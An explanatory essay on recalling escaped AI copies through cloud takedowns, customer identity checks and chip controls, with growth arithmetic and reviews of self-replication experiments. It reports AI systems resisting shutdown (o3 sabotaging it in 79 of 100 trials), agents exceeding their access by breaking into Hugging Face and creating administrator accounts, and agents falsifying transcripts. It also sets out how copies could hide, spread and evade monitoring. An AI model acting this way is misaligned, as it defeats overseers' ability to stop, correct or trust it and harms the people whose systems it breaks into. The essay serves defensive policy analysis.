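# Could cloud takedowns, customer checks and chip controls stop escaped AI copies?

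## What does it mean to recall an escaped AI copy?

An escaped copy of an AI model is an instance of that model running on machines where neither the model's developer nor the machines' owner has authorised it. A recall means stopping all the escaped copies, or enough of them that the rest die out, and keeping them stopped. A developer can switch off its own servers, but it can't switch off a stranger's server, let alone a few thousand strangers' laptops. Researchers and policymakers have proposed building a way to stop such copies into computing infrastructure, through cloud companies' powers over their machines, identity checks on the people who rent them, and controls inside the chips.

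Concern about escaped AI copies predates any model that could operate as one. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study from the AI evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described a set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can, without help, make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. They deliberately left out the ability to escape a developer's control, because a model could also get out through theft or a leak. Their agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023, completed only the easiest of twelve practice tasks.

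An AI copy counts as escaped if it runs without permission. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on a home computer has authorised it, so it has not escaped. If that model then installs itself on a neighbour's computer, the new instance is an escaped copy. An instance on a rented cloud server is also an escaped copy if the provider believes its customer is an ordinary business.

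"Escaped" also suggests that a single agent has got out, which may be wrong. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that copying a model's weights out of a laboratory counts as an escape by the agent only if all copies of those weights are one agent, and says there are many reasons to doubt that they are. The answer matters little for a recall, because two copies on two machines must each be stopped, whether they count as one agent or two.

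### Weights, inference and accelerators

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight, or parameter, helps set how strongly one part of a long calculation affects another, and training finds good values for them. To run the finished model, a process called inference, a computer loads the weights into memory, takes in some text and calculates a continuation one fragment at a time. To act in the world, the model also needs a harness, a program that carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back to it. A working copy therefore consists of weights, inference software and a harness. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models copied all three from one test server to the next. Inference software and harnesses are small and easy to find online, but someone has to steal,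 leak or publish the weights.

Any computer with enough memory can in principle run a trained AI model, a process called inference. It runs much faster on an accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. The few organisations that can train such a model are therefore far outnumbered by those that can run one once they have the file. For this reason, Barnett considers restrictions on inference substantially harder to enforce than restrictions on training.

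### How much memory a copy needs

Memory decides which machines can host a copy. The requirement follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = (number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Anyone with the file can round the parameters to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model's output somewhat worse. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing. It grows with the length of that text, so an agent on a long task needs more than a chatbot answering one question.

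The weights of a model with 9 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 9 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 billion bytes, or 4.5 gigabytes (GB).

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 16 bits | A machine with room for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 18 GB | A laptop or recent phone with 8 GB of memory or more |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 54 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card (16 GB is tight) |
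| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2,000 GB | A data-centre server with at least seven 80 GB accelerators |

The trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and each accelerator holds 80 GB, so a copy needs at least seven accelerators, which leaves 60 GB for working memory. Servers of this kind usually have eight, so in practice a copy occupies a whole server.

Real set-ups match the arithmetic. Air and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB accelerator, which can hold even the 16-bit version, and a 122-billion-parameter model on two. The larger model would need 244 GB at 16 bits, but two such accelerators hold only 160 GB, so its weights must have used roughly ten bits per parameter or fewer. Barnett puts the top open-weight models at about 1,000 GB, the size of a trillion parameters at 8 bits each.

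Size also affects how easily a copy can move unnoticed. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that self-copying models were an immediate threat, partly because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. That is a fair point about the largest models, but a much weaker one about a 4.5 GB file, which is about the size of a downloaded film. Hardly anyone monitors a home network, either.

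Smaller copies are less capable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at the AI developer Anthropic concerning connected appliances, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the separate steps of replication, but they still made mistakes when combining them.

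### Power, a network connection and a way to pay

A running copy also needs uninterrupted electricity. If the power fails, the copy loses its working memory and stops running, though the weights file on the disk survives. A copy that loses only its network connection keeps running, but it cannot earn money, receive instructions or spread.

A copy running on someone else's hardware has to pay for it or use it without permission, and one copy might do both at different times. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside a major laboratory uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. The agent later pays for more computing power from cryptocurrency accounts funded by rewards for reporting software bugs. By the time researchers try to isolate the original system, several outside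 copies are already running.

Defenders can try to cut off each of these needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. A system needs all five to operate at global scale, but only some of them to survive in one place. A copy on a home computer needs the household's power and, to spread, its internet connection. Cutting power or networks widely enough to stop such copies would disrupt everyone else too, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment.

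### Stored weights and running copies

A weights file on a disk does nothing until something loads it into memory and runs it. That could be a person, another running copy, or an instruction that tells the machine to launch certain programs whenever it starts up. Servers routinely use such instructions. One of the twelve practice tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023 was to write a script that restarted the agent automatically after its machine rebooted.

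Switching off a machine ends the running copy but leaves the weights file, which can be used to start another. Deleting the file as well would be better, but nobody can prove that every copy of it is gone. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem and notes that ordinary training already scatters many copies and intermediate versions of a model across different chips. Deleting every copy of an open-weight model is hopeless, since thousands of people may legally hold the file.

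A recall, as defined here, requires that none of the escaped AI's files are run again on machines whose owners have not agreed to it. This is less demanding than destroying every file, but the requirement has no end date because the files do not expire.

### Stopping a model on one's own servers and on other people's

A developer knows where instances are running on its own servers and has the administrator rights to end them. Shutting them down still takes some organising because large systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI rebuilt its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous.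 Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

None of this applies to a machine that belongs to someone else. The developer has no login there, cannot see the model's reasoning, and may not know that the machine exists.

Proposed law has mostly addressed the easier case, stopping a model on servers its company controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference of their own models. It covers models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The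 company would then have to stop running the model but preserve its weights. The German broadcaster DW explained the "kill switch" as a company disabling or throttling its own technical processes. A company could do this on every server it controls without affecting copies elsewhere.

### The four tasks of a recall

Stopping copies on other people's machines consists of four tasks: finding the copies, reaching the machines, shutting the copies down, and preventing restarts from stored weights.

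Finding copies means learning which machines are running them. Reaching a copy means getting a person or mechanism into a position to act on its machine. That could be the cloud provider's administrator, the owner, a police force with a court order, or a control inside the chip. Investigators may know which building houses a copy and still have no power over anyone in it.

Stopping a copy is usually easy once the machine it runs on is within reach, provided the command acts on the machine, but success is less certain if the command depends on the model's cooperation. *How to Count AIs* describes tests in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit, checked whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. It resisted less when the researchers reworded the instruction, so that rate can't be assumed for o3 in other conditions,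 let alone for later models. Still, the result is a good reason to cut the power or suspend the whole machine instead of sending the model a request.

Preventing restarts is the easiest task to forget. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident, from "threat neutralization", which must follow before anyone relaxes the containment. Without neutralization, conditions return to what they were before. A hostile system might have left dormant clones on scattered devices, ready to restart once the emergency measures end. If the model is open-weight, a copy doesn't need a hidden file of its own, because Zhou and Freeman point out that it can download the weights again from a public site.

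A copy stays stopped only if all four tasks succeed, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders find 90% of the copies, can reach 90% of those, stop 90% of the ones they reach, and keep 90% of those from restarting. They would keep only about 66% of the copies stopped (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the other third would still be running or would soon restart. Very good results on three tasks therefore cannot make up for a poor result on the fourth.

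### Four families of measures

In a takedown, a cloud provider suspends the account or machine that hosts a copy. This is a way to reach and stop the copy, and the provider's billing and usage records can help find it.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to verify its customers' identities. They help find escaped copies by tying a rented machine to a name. They also help prevent restarts, because a copy that loses one account needs another credible identity to open the next.

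Remote attestation is a signed report from a chip that lets a distant party check which hardware and software are running. It mainly helps people find escaped copies, because a machine that cannot show it is running an approved program deserves a closer look, but the report alone does not stop a copy from running.

Chip controls prevent an accelerator from working without an operating licence (a signed permission that expires), or let someone disable it remotely. On chips that have them, these controls help with reaching a copy, stopping it and preventing it from restarting. Unlike the other measures, licences can stop a copy that nobody has found, because everything running on a chip stops when its licence lapses.

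These measures are at very different stages of development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades interventions by technological readiness. It gives data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, the top grade, meaning they face no technological hurdle. The lowest grade, for ideas without a working prototype, goes to controls built into chips and to monitoring or restricting consumer hardware (the computers, graphics cards, phones and connected appliances sold to the public). A 4.5 GB copy on consumer hardware needs neither a cloud account nor a data-centre accelerator.

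## How fast could copies spread, and how complete must a shutdown be?

A shutdown that misses some copies only delays their spread, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the survivors multiply. If defenders stop 90% of the copies, the rest will return to the original number in a little over three months if they double every month, or a little over three hours if they double every hour.

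The evidence on speed comes mostly from laboratory tests in which researchers deliberately leave machines vulnerable to the model. These tests give a fair idea of how fast the tested models could spread at most, but they are a poor guide to how the models would fare among machines with working defences.

### Copying onto an easy target

In the earliest tests, the model already had access to a second machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai and reported that 11 could replicate. Some copied themselves to another machine without explicit instructions, or planned how to survive a shutdown command. One model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family succeeded in 70% of attempts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, had judged the risk from their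 own models to be minimal. On *RepliBench*, a separate suite of 86 replication tasks, five leading models succeeded on many components of replication but did not yet pose a credible threat.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instead required their agent to break into a second server before it could install anything there. They made this easy. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and copy a model across. Each server had one planted weakness and lacked the defences a company would normally run. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered test questions.

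| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |

Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's instead. The 81% is therefore Opus 4.6's rate for installing a Qwen model, which would do the next round of copying at Qwen's lower rate. Only someone who had stolen Opus's weights could start a chain of copies that kept up the 81% rate.

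Most of the recent progress was in installing the copies. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, took control of the target in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 of those. The older model could already break into these poorly defended targets, but it usually failed at moving a large file and setting up the software to run it. AI companies train their models to do this kind of ordinary technical work well.

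Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* puts the average at about 50 minutes per successful hop. Having the machines in four countries did not hinder the agent, but it would make them harder to shut down.

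This was one successful chain. When the researchers ran later hops many times with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The drop shows that a rate measured on one kind of machine may not hold on the next, but because the targets differed, it doesn't prove that copies get worse with each generation.

The experiment did not test how copies would find targets. A copy needs a machine it can reach, with a weakness it can exploit and enough accelerator memory. Only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have suitable accelerators, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck to spread in the wild.

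### From single copies to a growing population

Palisade also built a public simulator that combines the measured copying times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings from a single copy, or one about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, and the estimate also seems to require every copy to be as capable as Opus. With 50 minutes per attempt, the population would double about every two hours at a 33% success rate and about every ten hours at 6%.

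Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give a slower and more realistic picture in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that fits on a single 80 GB accelerator. They released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to 20.4 machines on average. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the worm ran short of machines it could easily enter. Exponential growth to the same total would have meant doubling about every 1.6 days, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show much exponential growth, because five doublings would fill it.

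The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The main runs used a shared pool of accelerators. Guan and colleagues say this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one accelerator. In a separate test on machines with their own accelerators, the worm set up a complete new copy, including the model, in 69% of 32 attempts.

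Most of the 20.4 machines would not count as hosting a full copy of the model. Of the 33 machines, 28 had no accelerator, so the worm put only its agent program on them and sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. Stopping the few machines with models would leave the rest without a model, but defenders would have to stop all the models at about the same time. The worm redirects requests when one of those machines disappears, and its surviving parts can break into cleaned machines again.

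Older worms show how fast software can spread on the internet. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, a 2026 paper on the security of AI trading systems, recounts that the Code Red worm reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day. Spreading from one machine to even 200,000 takes between 17 and 18 doublings, so the average doubling time was under 82 minutes. Slammer, a later worm, infected most of the machines vulnerable to it within about ten minutes, which is too fast for a human response.

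Those worms were tiny programs, while an AI copy has to move gigabytes. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, a 4.5 GB model takes half an hour to send. The 119 GB of files for Palisade's larger Qwen model would take 13 hours, or 16 minutes over a data-centre link of one gigabit per second. Copies would therefore spread more slowly than Slammer, but sending the files doesn't take long enough to explain the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect for small models on cheap connected devices. The search for suitable machines probably explains the rest.

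A doubling time of three days is a convenient illustration for working through the consequences, but the true figure could be an hour or a year. With a three-day doubling time, each copy makes one new copy every 4.3 days on average, which is far slower than anything in Palisade's laboratory and somewhat slower than the Toronto worm.

### Could copies stay hidden?

How fast the population grows also depends on how long copies survive, and people disagree about how long that would be. In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" scenario in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. It argued that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down copies running on many hidden clusters of machines. Untracked accelerators, including gaming cards sold in shops, are scattered around the world. An AI with money could hire people to collect them, or rent machines through front companies.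 The hardware needed to run one model fits in an ordinary office. The copies could also split into hundreds of cells with separate accounts and security, so that police who found one would learn nothing about the others. If police had a 95% chance of closing each of 200 cells, about ten would survive.

Sceptics reply that copies can't sign a lease or open a bank account under their own names, so they would depend on stolen identities and on people who don't ask questions. Every paid job leaves a trace, and a bigger operation leaves more traces. Legitimate companies will always have far more accelerators than the copies. Moving a large model is also conspicuous, and Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signals that defenders could look for. Experts told Live Science that the bigger concern was criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

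*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case from October 2026 that fits that worry, in which a malicious agent looks for exposed language models to hijack and recruits other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. An agent that hijacks a model someone else is already running doesn't need to move any weights, so the objection about suspicious file transfers doesn't apply. A recall of escaped copies would also miss the hijacked model, because its owner authorised it to run.

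I think much of the disagreement comes down to whether the cells would really be independent.

Cells that run the same weights will tend to behave alike, so a trace that exposes one may expose most of them. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Sceptics have a good case that escaped copies would stay few and poor, but a recall fails if even a few poor copies survive and keep spreading.

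For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gathered evidence on how well the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could stay hidden. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. In a video on the findings, Wiblin (2026) says such a deployment would probably not last. To survive for weeks, an agent has to keep its login details working, create backups and communicate with them discreetly, and leave consistent cloud logs and billing records, and one bad mistake can end the deployment.

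The agents often made mistakes. Some encoded suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude, wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of getting round the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the effective ones from the ineffective ones. Rein estimated that a rogue Claude trying to do anything meaningful would be found out within days, or weeks at most. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

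These results support the sceptics, at least for the models of early 2026. But Rein's estimate is for an AI company's own network, where staff keep detailed records and have good reason to read them. A copy on a stranger's laptop faces much less scrutiny. The models' poor judgement also offers some protection, but AI companies are working hard to improve it. METR plans to repeat its tests every six months.

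### What a partial shutdown buys

Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days, and a shutdown removes a fraction c of them at once. A fraction 1 − c remains. The population is back to its old size when enough doublings have made up the loss:

regrowth time = T × log2(1 ÷ (1 − c))

The logarithm is the number of doublings the copies need to recover their earlier number. They need one doubling if half are removed and two if three quarters are. With a T of three days, removing 90% of the copies delays them by about 10 days, removing 99% by about 20 days, and removing 99.9% by about 30 days. Each further step is much harder than the one before but adds the same ten days. Defenders who complete 90% of each of the four tasks of a recall keep only 66% of the copies stopped, which delays the copies by less than five days.

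The regrowth time is also the longest that defenders can wait between shutdowns without letting the population grow. The population shrinks if they remove 90% of the copies every week, but grows if they need two weeks to prepare each round.

Delay has a cost of its own. Copies that spread undetected for L days multiply by

growth during the delay = 2^(L ÷ T)

If the number of copies doubles every three days, a two-week delay gives about 25 times as many. Air and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. In that time the number of copies would grow tenfold, enough to cancel out a shutdown that removes 90% of them.

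A delay between finding copies and acting on them does similar damage. If investigators have a list of every copy on Monday and all the providers act on Thursday, the population will have doubled by then, and half the copies will not be on the list. After two weeks, the list would cover only about 4% of them. Large police operations against criminal networks can take months to coordinate, so the list would be nearly useless by the time they acted unless investigators kept it up to date.

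### How long a copy can be allowed to live

Defenders don't have to strike all at once. They can also find and stop copies continuously, as spam filters and antivirus companies do with their own targets. What matters then is how long the average copy lasts. At a doubling time of T, each copy produces a new one every T ÷ ln 2 days on average, where ln 2 is about 0.69. A copy that stops sooner than that has usually not replaced itself, so numbers fall if

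average life of a copy < T ÷ ln 2

If T is three days, the limit is about 4.3 days. That has to cover noticing the copy, contacting whoever controls the machine, persuading them to act, and shutting it down.

| Doubling time | Regrowth after removing 90% | After 99% | After 99.9% | Growth in a two-week delay | Average life must be under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 10 hours | Copies run out of machines first | 1.4 hours |
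| 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | 25-fold | 4.3 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 199 days | 299 days | 1.4-fold | 43 days |

At a doubling time of an hour, only automatic measures could keep up. At 30 days, ordinary emails and court orders might do.

Luck matters once few copies are left. Suppose that T is three days and the average copy lasts six days, so that the population still grows, though slowly. If a shutdown leaves one copy, there is a 72% chance that its line (the copy and all its descendants) dies out. If it leaves ten independent copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 4% (0.72 to the tenth power). A shutdown can therefore succeed without catching every copy, but it has to come very close.

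### Where the simple formulas go wrong

The formulas depend on three assumptions that don't hold for long: copies can always find free machines, they spread at a constant rate, and nobody fixes the weaknesses they use.

A limited supply of machines slows the copies' recovery after a shutdown. Suppose that copies occupy 90% of the machines that could host them, and a shutdown removes 99% of the copies. With a T of three days, the simple formula predicts a full recovery in 20 days. With the limit included, the copies would hold about 48% of the machines after 20 days and need about 30 days to return to 90%, because the last free machines are hard to find. The limit can also mislead defenders. A population that has filled nearly every available machine barely grows, so anyone measuring it just before the shutdown would conclude that the copies spread slowly. The shutdown then frees most of the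 machines, and the survivors spread at full speed again.

Growth may not be exponential either. The worm that Guan and colleagues built gained about three machines a day on average. If it kept that pace regardless of how many copies were left, it would replace 18 lost machines in six days and 20 in less than seven. Removing the last few percent would then barely delay its recovery, unless that removed the final copy.

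Fixing weaknesses helps most, because a cleaned machine then stays clean. Patching worked well against older worms, which carried a fixed set of attacks. The Toronto worm works out an attack for each machine it meets, and it used three weaknesses published after its model's training ended, so fixing one weakness blocks only one way in. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that isolating infected machines, dividing networks into separate segments, cancelling stolen login details and patching still block the paths such a worm uses to spread.

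### Copies on machines nobody can reach

Some copies may run where no available measure works, such as on a home computer whose owner hasn't noticed them or in a data centre whose operator won't cooperate. Their share limits how much of the population any one-off shutdown can remove, and better detection in the cloud doesn't raise that limit. If 10% of copies are out of reach, even a perfect operation removes only 90%, and with a doubling time (T) of three days the population returns to its original size in ten days. If 20% are out of reach, it takes seven days.

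Continuous takedowns run into the same problem, though less abruptly. Suppose one in ten new copies lands on a machine defenders can't reach, and defenders stop the other nine as soon as they start. The unreachable copies still multiply at a tenth of the original rate, so they double every 30 days instead of every three. If the AI favors unreachable machines, these copies double faster.

But slowing the copies' spread that much makes it easier to shrink their population. Copies on unreachable machines don't last forever, because owners reinstall their systems, replace old computers or notice that something is using all their memory. If nine in ten new copies are stopped immediately, the population shrinks as long as the rest last less than 43 days on average. That limit falls to under nine days if only half are stopped, and to 4.3 days if none are.

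## Can cloud providers find and shut down the copies they host?

A cloud provider can close an account that someone identifies as running an escaped copy, but it can't yet search its own machines for such copies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined how cloud companies could help regulate AI. They rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible and already common. They judged that providers could not yet cut off a particular model wherever it runs, because they would have to look at customers' code or data to learn which model each customer was running. Copies in the cloud should still be among the easiest to stop, because providers control every machine they rent out.

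### From a complaint to a suspended account

Many takedowns start with a complaint. A company under attack tells the provider when the attack happened and which internet address it came from. An AI developer that had lost its weights could report the address that received them. The provider may also detect a problem through its own fraud and abuse checks.

Staff then have to match the address to an account and a machine. Cloud addresses pass from one customer to the next, so staff look up who held the address at that minute. Agents can make this harder by moving often and sending traffic through other people's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and a command system that kept moving between public services. Some of the agents' traffic also went through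 a workspace they had hijacked at Modal, another cloud company. Tracing that traffic would have led to Modal, and closing the workspace would have left the models running.

The provider's terms of service usually give it enough authority to act without a court order. A copy that rented a server under a false name, for example, has already broken those terms. Heim and colleagues suggest adding explicit rules on AI to them. A court order takes longer, but it can compel a reluctant provider to act and allow access to the customer's data. Without one, providers leave that data alone unless the customer agrees or they need access to keep their systems working.

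Suspending a workload takes little time. The provider can also slow a suspicious workload while it investigates. Disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it powered on is often better than switching it off, because this stops the copy from spreading while preserving its working memory for investigators.

Staff should revoke the account's passwords and access keys at the same moment they shut down the machine. A copy with a working key can start a new machine minutes after losing the old one, and it may have made spare keys. When OpenAI cleaned up its own systems in July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

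Preserving evidence means saving the machine's disk and memory, along with the provider's logs. If the machine hosted an escaped AI, the saved disk contains its weights, so someone could restart the AI from the evidence. The machine's own logs may also be unreliable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Billing records are safer evidence because customers normally can't edit them.

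The last step is to warn other providers. Cloud companies already exchange information about fraud. Payment details, internet addresses and account names would help them find a copy's other machines. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would help less, because rounding the weights changes the fingerprint and, if the model is open-weight, thousands of legitimate customers have the same file.

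Security teams take most of these steps every day against spammers and fraudsters. They have not yet taken them against an escaped AI because a full escape remains hypothetical, although agents have broken into systems and out of their own confinement (Sourbut, 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*). The untried parts are recognising that a customer is an AI, storing evidence that contains dangerous weights, and closing accounts at many companies before the remaining copies react. Gruetzemacher lists several response frameworks and a playbook, most of them from 2025, but finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

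### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues set out what providers record, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with companies.

| Type of record | Examples | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address, login times | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, at some cost in speed |
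| Chip measurements, which some providers collect | How busy the processors and memory are | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, data, the model itself | Providers don't normally look |

These records work well for spotting the training of very large models, which is what Heim and colleagues had in mind. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in a 2023 U.S. executive order, would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for 90 days. Very few customers rent that many, so a provider looking for such runs can ignore almost everyone else, and that would include a copy of a trillion-parameter model, which needs eight accelerators.

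Monitoring small customers more closely would not help much, because an escaped copy looks to the provider much like a company's customer-service chatbot running on an open-weight model. Both download a large file and then take in and send out modest amounts of text. The provider can probably tell that both machines are doing inference, and it may be able to estimate the size of each model from the memory in use. But memory use and power draw don't show whether anyone gave permission for the model to run.

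Automatic classifiers would also raise mostly false alarms, because escaped copies would be rare. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that could distinguish ten types of AI model from hardware measurements with 95% accuracy, and they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a detector for escaped copies were equally accurate, and ten of a provider's 100,000 inference customers were escaped copies. The detector would flag nine or ten of the copies and about 5,000 innocent customers. Only about one alarm in 500 would be right, so no provider could suspend accounts on that basis.

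A provider is more likely to notice a copy by what it does to others. Scanning strangers' machines for weaknesses, sending tens of gigabytes to a new address or opening several accounts with one stolen card would all attract attention today, whether an AI or a person did it. Copies that avoid such behaviour are harder to spot. One that does paid work, pays its bills and rents a second server when it can afford to looks like a growing business, even though it is spreading. Confidential computing, which hides a workload even from the machine's operator, would leave the provider with even fewer clues.

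Barnett and colleagues describe shutting down AI systems in data centres as relatively straightforward, but think finding the hardware running a rogue AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible. A copy in the cloud could therefore be hard to find but relatively easy to shut down once found.

### Paying customers, stolen accounts and compromised providers

A copy that pays for its own account is easy to stop once the provider has identified it. Nobody else depends on the account, so the provider can suspend everything in it. Finding the copy is harder because there is no hacked customer to complain. Unless the copy attacks someone, the best leads are a false identity or a payment from a suspicious source.

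A copy running on a stolen account is harder to spot because the account belongs to a real customer with a payment history. A small business may notice a bill for eight accelerators it didn't rent, but a company that rents thousands might overlook them. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it could double ten times before even an attentive customer sees a monthly bill. Suspending the whole account would also take down the victim's own services, so the provider needs the victim's help to work out which machines and access keys belong to the intruder.

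OpenAI's agents showed how useful other people's accounts can be. They ran code in the Modal customer's workspace from 9 July and were still using it on 12 July. Modal said that its platform was never compromised, and nothing suggests otherwise, so its systems could have been working as intended while an intruder used a customer's machine. At another company, the agents used a customer's account to store files and stolen credentials for four days.

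The worst of these cases is a copy inside a compromised provider. If it controlled the provider's management software, it could assign itself idle machines, keep them off the bills and read any takedown request. The provider could no longer trust its list of what was running. It might have to shut down and rebuild whole clusters, interrupting service for every customer on them. If the provider couldn't do that, the owner of the building could cut the power, or network companies could disconnect the site.

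Something close to this happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. They read secrets that included login details for the company's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster.

### How well do neoclouds protect their machines?

Neoclouds, the smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, have the hardware a copy needs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers rented or borrowed machines as ordinary customers would, then tried to access other customers' machines.

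Testers were often able to break out of their own virtual machines and read other customers' data. They used publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old, and commercial AI models with the usual safety limits. At one provider, a chain of weaknesses let them run code in another customer's space, which they demonstrated between two accounts of their own. The customers whose data was exposed included banks, universities, AI laboratories and the intelligence agency of a large country. Together is the only neocloud the testers knew of that pays outsiders to report flaws.

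The providers fixed what the testers reported, always within 90 days, and the one that had exposed the intelligence agency took less than a week. That is quick for a software fix, but a takedown would need to be faster. Skilled people ran the tests, so the results don't show how often an AI agent would succeed alone. Nanos and colleagues found no surge in most of the statistics on newly published software flaws since AI models became good at finding them. Neglected maintenance, which providers can fix, seems to be the more immediate problem.

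MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* summarises a short post by Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves there. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially, with help from companies that have strong security models.

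The SemiAnalysis tests support the claim about weak security, but there is less evidence for the prediction about what agents will want. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and had no evident interest in finding new machines to run on. Still, an agent that wanted to multiply would have good reason to choose a neocloud, because vulnerable machines with accelerators are scarce elsewhere and a neocloud may have thousands of accelerators under one set of controls.

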